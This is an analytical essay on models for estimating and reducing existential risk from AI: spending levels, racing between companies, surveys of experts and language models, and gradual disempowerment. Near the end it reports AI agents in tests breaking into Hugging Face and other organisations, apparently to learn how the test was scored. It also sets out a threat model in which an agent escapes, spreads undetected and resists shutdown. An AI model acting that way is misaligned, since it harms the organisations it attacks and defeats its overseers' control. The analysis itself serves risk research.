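The average in the first row is about half the result at the central values, although the average risk is the same. Values that weaken the case for spending lower the result more than values that strengthen it raise the result. If the initial risk falls from 1 percent to zero, the best level of spending drops by 15.8 points, but if the risk rises to 2 percent, it rises by only 7.4 points. The best level is also lower when spending is very effective, because less is needed, and when it is very ineffective. The average isn't quite a recommendation, since each run finds the best choice for someone who already knows the values drawn.

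A more serious problem with these results is that the model appears to mismatch units, comparing ten years of spending with one year of lost consumption. At the central values, people spend 1.58 years of GDP to lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points. Jones values the life that remains after ten years, with discounting, at about 120 years of consumption, so this reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of consumption, and its cost is almost four times the benefit.

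If people are charged for all ten years, the best spending is zero at the central values and in more than four fifths of the runs in the first row. The 15.8 percent figure then requires an initial risk of 10 percent instead of 1 percent, and a risk of 5 percent justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year. These risks match a survey that Jones cites, in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 or 10 percent probability of existential catastrophe, depending on the wording of the question. So the model still supports very large spending for anyone who accepts such estimates, but not for someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent and shares Jones's view of how effectively spending reduces it.

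### A planner who would give up almost everything

Growiec and Prettner instead ask how much a planner would pay to remove the risk completely. They calculate the answer only for logarithmic utility (γ = 1). With a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth under AI, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

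In their units, the logarithm of consumption starts at about 10.8, and growth adds 0.30/0.03 = 10 to its discounted average, for a total of 20.8. A 10 percent chance of losing everything lowers the expected total by a tenth, or 2.08. Dividing consumption by e^2.08, or about 8, lowers its logarithm by the same amount, so the planner would give up seven eighths of consumption to avoid the risk. An economy growing at 30 percent would bring people back to today's consumption in about seven years, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds.

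This planner would give up a quarter of consumption every year to avoid even a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years.

If the planner can't remove the risk and must either accept it or do without the AI, how much risk to accept depends on whether wellbeing has a ceiling. Wellbeing has a ceiling only if γ is above 1, so the largest one-off risk the planner accepts drops from 45 percent at γ = 1 to 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5. At γ = 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

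With γ = 0.7 and 30 percent growth, wellbeing eventually grows by 9 percent a year. That is faster than the 3 percent discount rate, so the future with AI has infinite value, and even a small chance of reaching it outweighs everything else. With γ = 1.5, people today already have about 99.5 percent of the highest wellbeing they could ever reach, so they could gain almost nothing by taking the risk.

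The planner's willingness to pay does not reverse in this way. Growiec and Prettner note that with γ above 1, a planner would either refuse the AI or give up almost all consumption to make it safe, because people are so close to the ceiling on wellbeing that large cuts in consumption barely matter. This result, like the near-zero tolerance for risk, depends heavily on where Growiec and Prettner set the zero point of wellbeing.

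Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", and they cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. But the value of removing a risk is an upper limit on what people should pay. Their model has no equation for how much safety a given sum would buy, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

### Why a company would still race

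Even if everyone agreed that safety was worth this much, a company might refuse a delay that its whole industry would welcome. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates how much a delay would have to reduce the danger before a company would accept it.

Gan's measure is the drop in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay by all the companies, so a drop of 1 percent means that H falls by 0.01. If a common rule set the pace for three companies, they would accept another month whenever it lowered H by at least 0.25 percent. A racing company requires 8.3 percent, which is 33 times as much. The difference has three parts:

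- **Discounting, 0.25 percent.** A month's delay postpones the payoff, and at a discount rate of 3 percent a year this costs 0.25 percent of it. The common rule includes this cost too.
- **The shared hazard, 0.50 percent.** A company that slows down alone lowers the industry's hazard by only a third as much as all three slowing together, but it bears the whole cost of its own delay. The required drop in H therefore triples, from 0.25 to 0.75 percent.
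- **The contest for the prize, 7.5 percent.** A company that arrives later is less likely to win commercial leadership. This costs it another 2.5 percent of its payoff per month, which also triples.

When all the companies follow a common rule, they arrive together and their chances of winning stay equal, so the contest has no effect. The next table shows the result of removing each force separately.

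| What drives the companies | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both the contest and the shared hazard | 50% | 75% |
| The contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| The shared hazard only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

If we remove the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If we remove the shared hazard first, the contest explains only the remaining fall from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the effects of the two forces multiply.

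Gan assumes that racing companies devote half of their computing power to capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that choice rather than measuring it. At that strength, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. How much of the gap the contest explains also depends on the assumed danger. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

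In this model, one company achieves little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the total risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. Gan also finds that companies would choose the same slow pace without a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each company's research would advance all of them equally. Real publication is partial and late, and foreign rivals would benefit from it, so Gan treats this as an ideal case.

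### Everyone else who would die

Gan's common rule protects only what the companies have at stake, and a simple comparison shows how much that leaves out. To the owners of a company worth $1 trillion, cutting the risk of losing it by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion. To Americans as a whole, a similar cut is worth more than a thousand times as much, according to the method of Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

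Shulman and Thornley consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, a lower threshold than existential catastrophe. They use published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17 percent risk over a century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. They propose a US programme that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes vaccine research, safer laboratories, wastewater monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and up to about $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

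Shulman and Thornley assume that the programme lowers the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

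By the same calculation, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.06 points. The AI part would break even with a much smaller effect, only about a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that decade.

This calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States, or about 96 percent of the people the programme would protect. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would be too expensive for the United States alone but a bargain for a group of countries that shared the bill, though each country would prefer the others to pay.

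Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay. The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh applied the idea to human survival in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a May lecture published by the Australian Treasury. He adds that markets reward a company for a more capable model but not for safeguards that also protect its rivals' customers. Governments have weak incentives too, because voters notice the response to a disaster but not the prevention of one.

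### People who are not yet born

Leigh also describes extinction risk as a harm that people alive today impose on future generations. Future people can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, so their interests count only as far as people alive today care about them.

Philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist because of an extinction are its victims. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist have lost nothing. On the total view, the absence of their lives is itself a loss, possibly a far larger one than the deaths of everyone now alive. Even on the total view, an ordinary discount rate can make distant lives count for almost nothing. Leigh points out that at 5 percent a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

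A modest concern for the future can change the result in Jones's model. He adds one future generation, as large as today's population, and gives each of its members twice the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life. Optimal spending then rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP a year. If the cost is charged for all ten years, optimal spending rises from zero to about 2.7 percent.

Shulman and Thornley advise against basing government policy on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because that would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject. They propose that governments also count what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of later generations, which gives future people some weight without letting them outweigh everything else. If each American would pay $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges in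 which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation.

They expect that going further would add little safety, because protective measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and a 10 percent chance that it then becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 percent. If safer research halves the first chance, the total risk falls by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system has already halved the second chance, the same research lowers the total by only a quarter of a point.

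### Does money buy safety?

These spending figures depend on how much risk a given sum would remove, and nobody has measured that for AI. Shulman and Thornley say they can't fully defend their estimate of a 0.1 percentage point reduction. They ask readers to imagine many possible versions of the present world and argue that the programme would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

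Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones about how much risk spending can remove. Their programme costs about 1.4 percent of one year's US GDP and would remove about 5 percent of the total risk, whereas the same share of GDP removes about 0.5 percent in Jones's model. Jones's formula has no especially cheap measures to begin with, but Shulman and Thornley argue that governments have neglected these dangers so badly that many cheap measures remain. That seems plausible for AI, given how little governments have spent. If so, a few billion dollars could be an excellent investment even though, at a 1 percent risk, the best amount to spend in Jones's corrected model is zero. That would not justify spending 8 or 16 percent of GDP.

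Companies may also respond to better safety by taking more risks. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept the same pace. But they speed up because another month of delay now reduces the risk less, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

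For the same reason, Gan expects only a limited effect from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. If such audits led every company to raise the safety share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent, the companies would also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for their customers. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. A common rule on speed would lower the risk to 6 percent with the safety share still at 5 percent, and to 4 percent with the safety share at 25 percent.

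## How can these models be compared and tested?

The models described so far were built to answer different questions, so we can compare them more easily by applying their assumptions to the same problem. Suppose people plan to run an AI for 20 years, and the hazard rate averages 1 percent a year.

| Assumption about the yearly hazard | Chance of catastrophe in 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1 percent throughout | 18.1% |
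| Rises steadily from 0.1 to 1.9 percent | 18.1% |
| 0.1 or 1.9 percent, with a new draw at equal odds every year | 18.1% |
| 0.1 or 1.9 percent, with one draw at the start that lasts | 16.8% |
| The same lasting draw, but a reliable test after five years reveals it and people stop if it is 1.9 percent | 5.5% |

With a constant or steadily rising hazard, only the date of the catastrophe is random. Yearly draws make the hazard path random too, but they change the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point because good and bad years nearly cancel. A lasting draw lowers the risk by 1.3 points because averaging over unknown hazards raises the chance of survival. Adding the test and the power to stop lowers it by another 11 points.

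The test lowers the risk from 16.8 to 5.5 percent, and about half of that fall comes from running the AI for less time. In half of cases people stop after five years, so the planned run averages 12.5 years. If they ran the AI for 12.5 years whatever the hazard, the risk would be 11.2 percent. The rest of the fall comes from stopping in the dangerous case. A test after ten years instead of five would leave a risk of 9.6 percent. All these figures assume that the danger ends when people switch the AI off.

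Lasting uncertainty about the hazard can change the risk much more than it does in the table. If there is a 90 percent chance that the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and a 10 percent chance that it is 9.1 percent, the average is still 1 percent, but the 20-year risk without a test is only 10.2 percent. The constant and rising hazards give the same risk only at the end of the 20 years. After ten years, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent with the constant hazard and 5.4 percent with the rising one, a difference that would matter to anyone thinking of stopping early.

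An author who wants a more realistic model should therefore first work out what people could discover and what they could do about it, which is more useful than adding yearly noise to the hazard. But no comparison of this kind can show whether an average of 1 percent is roughly correct.

### What can survival tell us?

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, but a record of years without one can be informative if it is long enough. *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) studies natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The genus *Homo* has survived these for about 2 million years. If the natural hazard were 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−2.3), or about 10 percent. A higher hazard would make survival even less likely, so the true rate is probably below 1 in 870,000.

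The same method gives only a very weak bound on the risk from AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT about four years ago, and the hazard rate would have to be 58 percent a year to reduce the chance of surviving those four years to 10 percent. Even that bound applies only to the systems people have used so far. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that their own bound offers no guarantee against dangers our ancestors did not face.

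Survival can also bias the evidence. Anyone looking back will find a record without human extinction, however dangerous the past was. People alive at the start of a period can reasonably treat surviving it as evidence about its risk, because they might not have survived. Nobody was in that position for most of the 2 million years, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that this bias is unlikely to affect their bounds much.

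A related problem is that records of near misses can understate both the frequency and the severity of dangerous incidents. Suppose a dangerous incident happens once every ten years on average, and half of these incidents end in extinction. Survivors would find only one incident every 20 years on average in their records, and people would have contained every one.

### Why do experts disagree?

Because there is so little to observe, many authors rely on expert opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses 1,321 AI researchers' answers to a 2023 survey question about the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, the average was 16 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

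Converting these answers into a hazard rate requires an assumption about the time period, because the question gives no deadline. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over 20 years means a hazard of 0.26 percent a year, but over a century it means 0.05 percent. The question also doesn't specify how fast AI will develop or what safety measures people will take. Gan's 75 percent risk, by contrast, is conditional on development going ahead at full speed.

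*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked 111 people with experience in AI how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that people can simply turn off an AI that behaves badly. The other group expected advanced AI to act as an agent with a drive towards self-preservation, which people may be unable to control. Overall, 35 percent of respondents agreed with the statement about turning AI off, and 51 percent agreed that such drives would emerge.

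These clusters differ in the structure of the model as well as its numbers. In the 20-year example, someone who trusts the off switch would estimate the risk at 5.5 percent if a good test is available. Someone who expects the AI to prevent a shutdown would estimate it at 16.8 percent even with the test. The average of the two estimates is about 11 percent, which neither person believes.

Field also finds that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 percent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 percent had heard of it, which doesn't fit the 63 percent figure. Field concludes that advocates of AI safety should begin by explaining the basic concepts.

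But the correlation doesn't show that learning about the arguments makes people worry. People who find the arguments weak have little reason to study them, and people who are already worried may choose to work on safety. A sceptic could also point out that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. The sample is also a problem, since only 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied. Fewer than a dozen respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field was based.

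### What can language models' estimates show?

In November 2026, Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a 90 percent interval and the most likely cause. Kauk repeated every query five times. The median estimate was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models gave estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The standard deviation of the human researchers' answers was five times as large. In 88 percent of the answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

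The narrow range is weak evidence about the true risk, because the models were trained on much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. Eighteen percent of their explanations referred to surveys, forecasters or researchers. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

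A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a large sample. If the errors of n estimates have a correlation of c with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Nobody knows the real correlation, but adding more models of the same kind would hardly help if it is anywhere near that high.

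Some of the patterns are harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper ends of the intervals. Results like these might follow if AI systems had some insight into their own capabilities, or if the expensive models had simply learned more from the literature on AI risk.

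Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates vary with measured capability, and whether they persist when developers withhold published estimates from the training data. Until someone runs these tests, the study is best read as a measurement of how current AI systems answer the question. This is useful because many people will ask it, but it is not a basis for choosing h.

### When several papers share one scenario

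Agreement between papers can mislead in the same way. The 75 percent risk in Gan's models comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating American AI companies. The group attributes this estimate to imaginary risk assessors "for the sake of example". It says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

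Gan has built four papers on this example, covering risk ceilings, racing companies, the division of computing power, and a pause agreed between two countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies the pause. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that secretly resumes development can catch up sooner, so deterring it requires more monitoring. In the main example, the countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes the pause impossible from the start. These durations, too, follow from Gan's scenario and are not forecasts.

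All four papers also assume the same growth in computing power and use the same fitted value for the productivity of safety research, so an error in that value would affect all four. Their shared finding that slower development can greatly reduce the risk is therefore one piece of evidence, not four. The evidence would be stronger if other researchers reached the same finding from separate estimates.

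*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites other estimates of the risk. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also puts the risk at 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, and Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25 percent. Gan treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and repeats the main calculations at 25 percent.

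| Result | Risk of 75% at full speed | Risk of 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after moving some computing power from customers to early safety research | 51% | 14% |
| Share of computing power above which customers should fund extra safety research | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Part of the extra risk from racing that the contest for the prize explains | 65% | 44% |

A company can take computing power for extra safety research from its customers or from its capability research. Slowing capability research delays the end of the takeoff period, when the company can give the freed computing power to customers. In Gan's model, if customers could then use more than 63.5 percent of all computing power (the share in the middle row), it is better to take the extra power from them now than to accept the delay. The full-speed risk does not affect this threshold because multiplying the hazard by a constant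 raises the value of safety research by the same proportion, whether the computing power comes from customers or from capability research.

Racing companies, by contrast, weigh the hazard against the prize and the cost of waiting, neither of which shrinks when the hazard does, so their behaviour depends on the level of risk. Below a full-speed risk of about 11.8 percent, Gan can't fit the model to the assumed racing speed, because the companies would exceed that speed even without competing for the prize. A reader who doubts the 75 percent figure has more reason to doubt the conclusions about racing than the threshold for customers.

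### Changing the numbers or changing the equation

Sensitivity analysis tests whether a result holds under different parameter values. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* varies how much of the hazard is state risk, how much of it comes late in the takeoff period, and how much a year's pause would help. The 63.5 percent threshold stays between 61.8 and 65.3 percent throughout.

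Assumptions about things other than the hazard matter far more. If the value of extra services to customers falls off faster than Gan's main version assumes, the threshold can rise to 240 percent. Customers can't use more than 100 percent of the computing power, so slowing capability research is then always the cheaper choice.

The tests of the hazard all use the same basic equation, in which safety knowledge reduces state risk and transition risk by the same proportion, so they can't reveal an error in that equation. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and will be 0.2 percent in ten years, at least three simple curves fit these two values.

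| How the hazard continues | Chance of catastrophe in the first 10 years | Hazard in year 50 | Chance of catastrophe within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off below 0.3 percent | 1.5% | 0.29% | 11% |
| Adds 0.1 points every ten years | 1.5% | 0.6% | 16% |
| Doubles every ten years | 1.4% | 3.2% | 36% |

Varying the slope of the straight line by half in each direction gives a 50-year risk of 11 to 21 percent. That range excludes the 36 percent that follows if the hazard doubles, even though it looks cautious. Ten years of data would hardly help to choose between the three curves, even if people could measure the hazard directly, because the curves stay so close together during that time.

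Changing a model's equations can also reverse the policy advice drawn from it. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model of racing firms, a higher hazard shortens the race if the danger ends when development stops (a transition risk), but can prolong it if the danger remains. Adjusting only the level of a transition risk would not reveal this. Similarly, the exponents in Aschenbrenner's formula may change as technology does. If safety measures are weak today but advanced AI later makes them powerful, an accurate measurement of the exponents today would wrongly suggest that catastrophe is unavoidable.

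Even when nobody can tell which version of a model is right, some policy may do fairly well in all of them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares fixed divisions of computing power across 13 versions of how safety research works. For each version, it measures regret, the economists' term for how much higher the risk is under a given division than under the best one for that version. In the ten versions where safety research does not also speed up capability, a single division comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best. Across all 13, the regret can reach 5.9 points.

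This comparison also shows that it is worth measuring whether safety research advances capability. If the regulator knew this, the largest regret would fall from 5.9 points to zero. Knowing whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.9, which is surprising because productivity seems to be the more important unknown. These results hold only for the fixed divisions and the 13 versions that Gan tried, and safety research is at least somewhat productive in all 13.

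Some inputs are already measurable. In the same model, if companies devote more than 64 percent of their computing power to capability research, they should shift some of it to safety work, because the cut would delay progress very little. This holds however much computing power customers could use later. According to the accounts *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites, at least 62 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2025 went to something other than paying customers, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. These figures include free users and internal use, so the true research share could still be below 64 percent. More detailed accounts could show whether it is, but no comparable source is known for the hazard rate.

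### Could lesser incidents reveal the hazard?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

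Incidents like these are evidence that AI systems can escape the limits people set for them. To estimate a hazard rate from them, one would need

h = incidents per year × chance that an incident becomes an existential catastrophe.

The number of incidents per year is the easier part, but people have to agree on what an incident is before they start counting. Seven hundred agents in one attack are closer to one incident than to 700, because they influenced one another. The count also has to be compared with the amount of use or testing, or a company that runs ten times as many tests will look ten times as dangerous. Companies also have to look for incidents and report them, or a rise in reports could mean only that detection has improved.

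The chance of escalation is much harder to estimate. If there have been two incidents and people contained both, the chance that the next one escalates could still be as high as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If there are two incidents a year, showing that the hazard is below 0.1 percent a year requires showing that the chance of escalation is below 1 in 2,000. That would take about 6,000 incidents without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years.

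Engineers face the same difficulty with aircraft. According to the AI Futures Project, the American aviation regulator allows at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours. Engineers estimate how often each component fails and calculate how often enough of them would fail together to cause a crash, because nobody can confirm such a low rate by flying a new aircraft and waiting for crashes.

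For an AI agent, the stages might be breaking out of a test environment, spreading undetected, and then preventing people from shutting it down. If each stage succeeds 1 time in 20 once the previous one has succeeded, an attempt passes all three about 1 time in 8,000. Researchers could estimate the probability of success at each stage from a few hundred controlled trials. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise ask for separate evidence for every step.

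As with Carlsmith's steps, the stages may be correlated. Suppose an AI skilled enough to break out can also avoid detection and resist shutdown. Then 1 attempt in 20 passes all three stages, which makes the danger 400 times as high as if the stages were independent. Trials that study the stages separately, with different systems, would not reveal the correlation.

It is also unclear whether the July attack was a step toward takeover. METR found that the AI seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. An AI that breaks into a company for that reason may have no interest in controlling people, or it may become dangerous once it has a larger goal that requires the same skills. Companies also tighten their controls after an incident and then deploy more capable systems, so last year's incident rate may be too high or too low as an estimate of next year's.

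Regulators could at least use incidents to check the people who estimate the risk. The AI Futures Project wants governments to rely on a weighted average of several assessors' estimates, and notes that judging such estimates afterwards is no use when a single failure is irreversible. But it also proposes separate limits for harms of different severity. Assessors who had to forecast break-ins as well as extinction would soon have a track record. If an assessor gave each of 80 events a 10 percent chance and 20 of them happened instead of the expected 8, regulators could give that assessor's estimates less weight. A bad record on break-ins would be a reason to distrust an assessor's estimates of extinction risk, though a good record would not prove those estimates sound.

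### A catastrophe without a date

A hazard rate describes an event that either has or has not happened at a given moment. Some researchers think people may lose control of their future without any such event. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. As AI replaces people in more roles, this dependence would weaken, and people would lose influence. This could happen without any AI rebelling, and each replacement may look sensible at the time.

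*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses irreversibly after a shock it would once have survived.

A hazard rate can describe a collapse of this kind if the model also tracks society's resilience. Suppose a large shock comes once every ten years on average, and the chance that it is fatal is e^(−R), where R measures resilience. If R falls from 5 to 1, the hazard rises from 0.07 to 3.7 percent a year. The shocks are no more frequent, so counting them alone would not reveal the increased danger.

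Gradual disempowerment is harder to model because it may end without a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path on which people hand over important decisions, lose meaningful influence, and finally lose every realistic way of getting it back. Delegation becomes a catastrophe only when this loss is permanent, since people who delegate may keep the right to overrule the AI and the means to replace it.

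A modeller could define the catastrophe as the moment when recovery becomes impossible. Suppose people's influence starts at 100 and falls by 3 points a year, and they can't recover it once it drops below some level between 20 and 60. The point of no return then comes between about 13 and 27 years from now. If every level from 20 to 60 is equally likely, there is an even chance that people have passed that point by year 20. If they haven't, the hazard at that moment is 15 percent a year.

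This gives a well-defined hazard rate, but people would struggle to use it. The rate applies only if the catastrophe has not happened yet, and in this case they would not know whether it had. They could not find out by surviving another year, because they would be alive either way. They would learn more by checking whether they could still reverse the changes, for instance by having a government agency or a power company operate without AI for a week.

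Switching the AI off, the response that mattered most in the 20-year example, could become impossible in the same gradual way. The test after five years lowers the risk to 5.5 percent only because people can still switch the AI off. If by then they depended on it so much that they had only a 50 percent chance of managing without it, the same perfect test would leave a risk of 11 percent.
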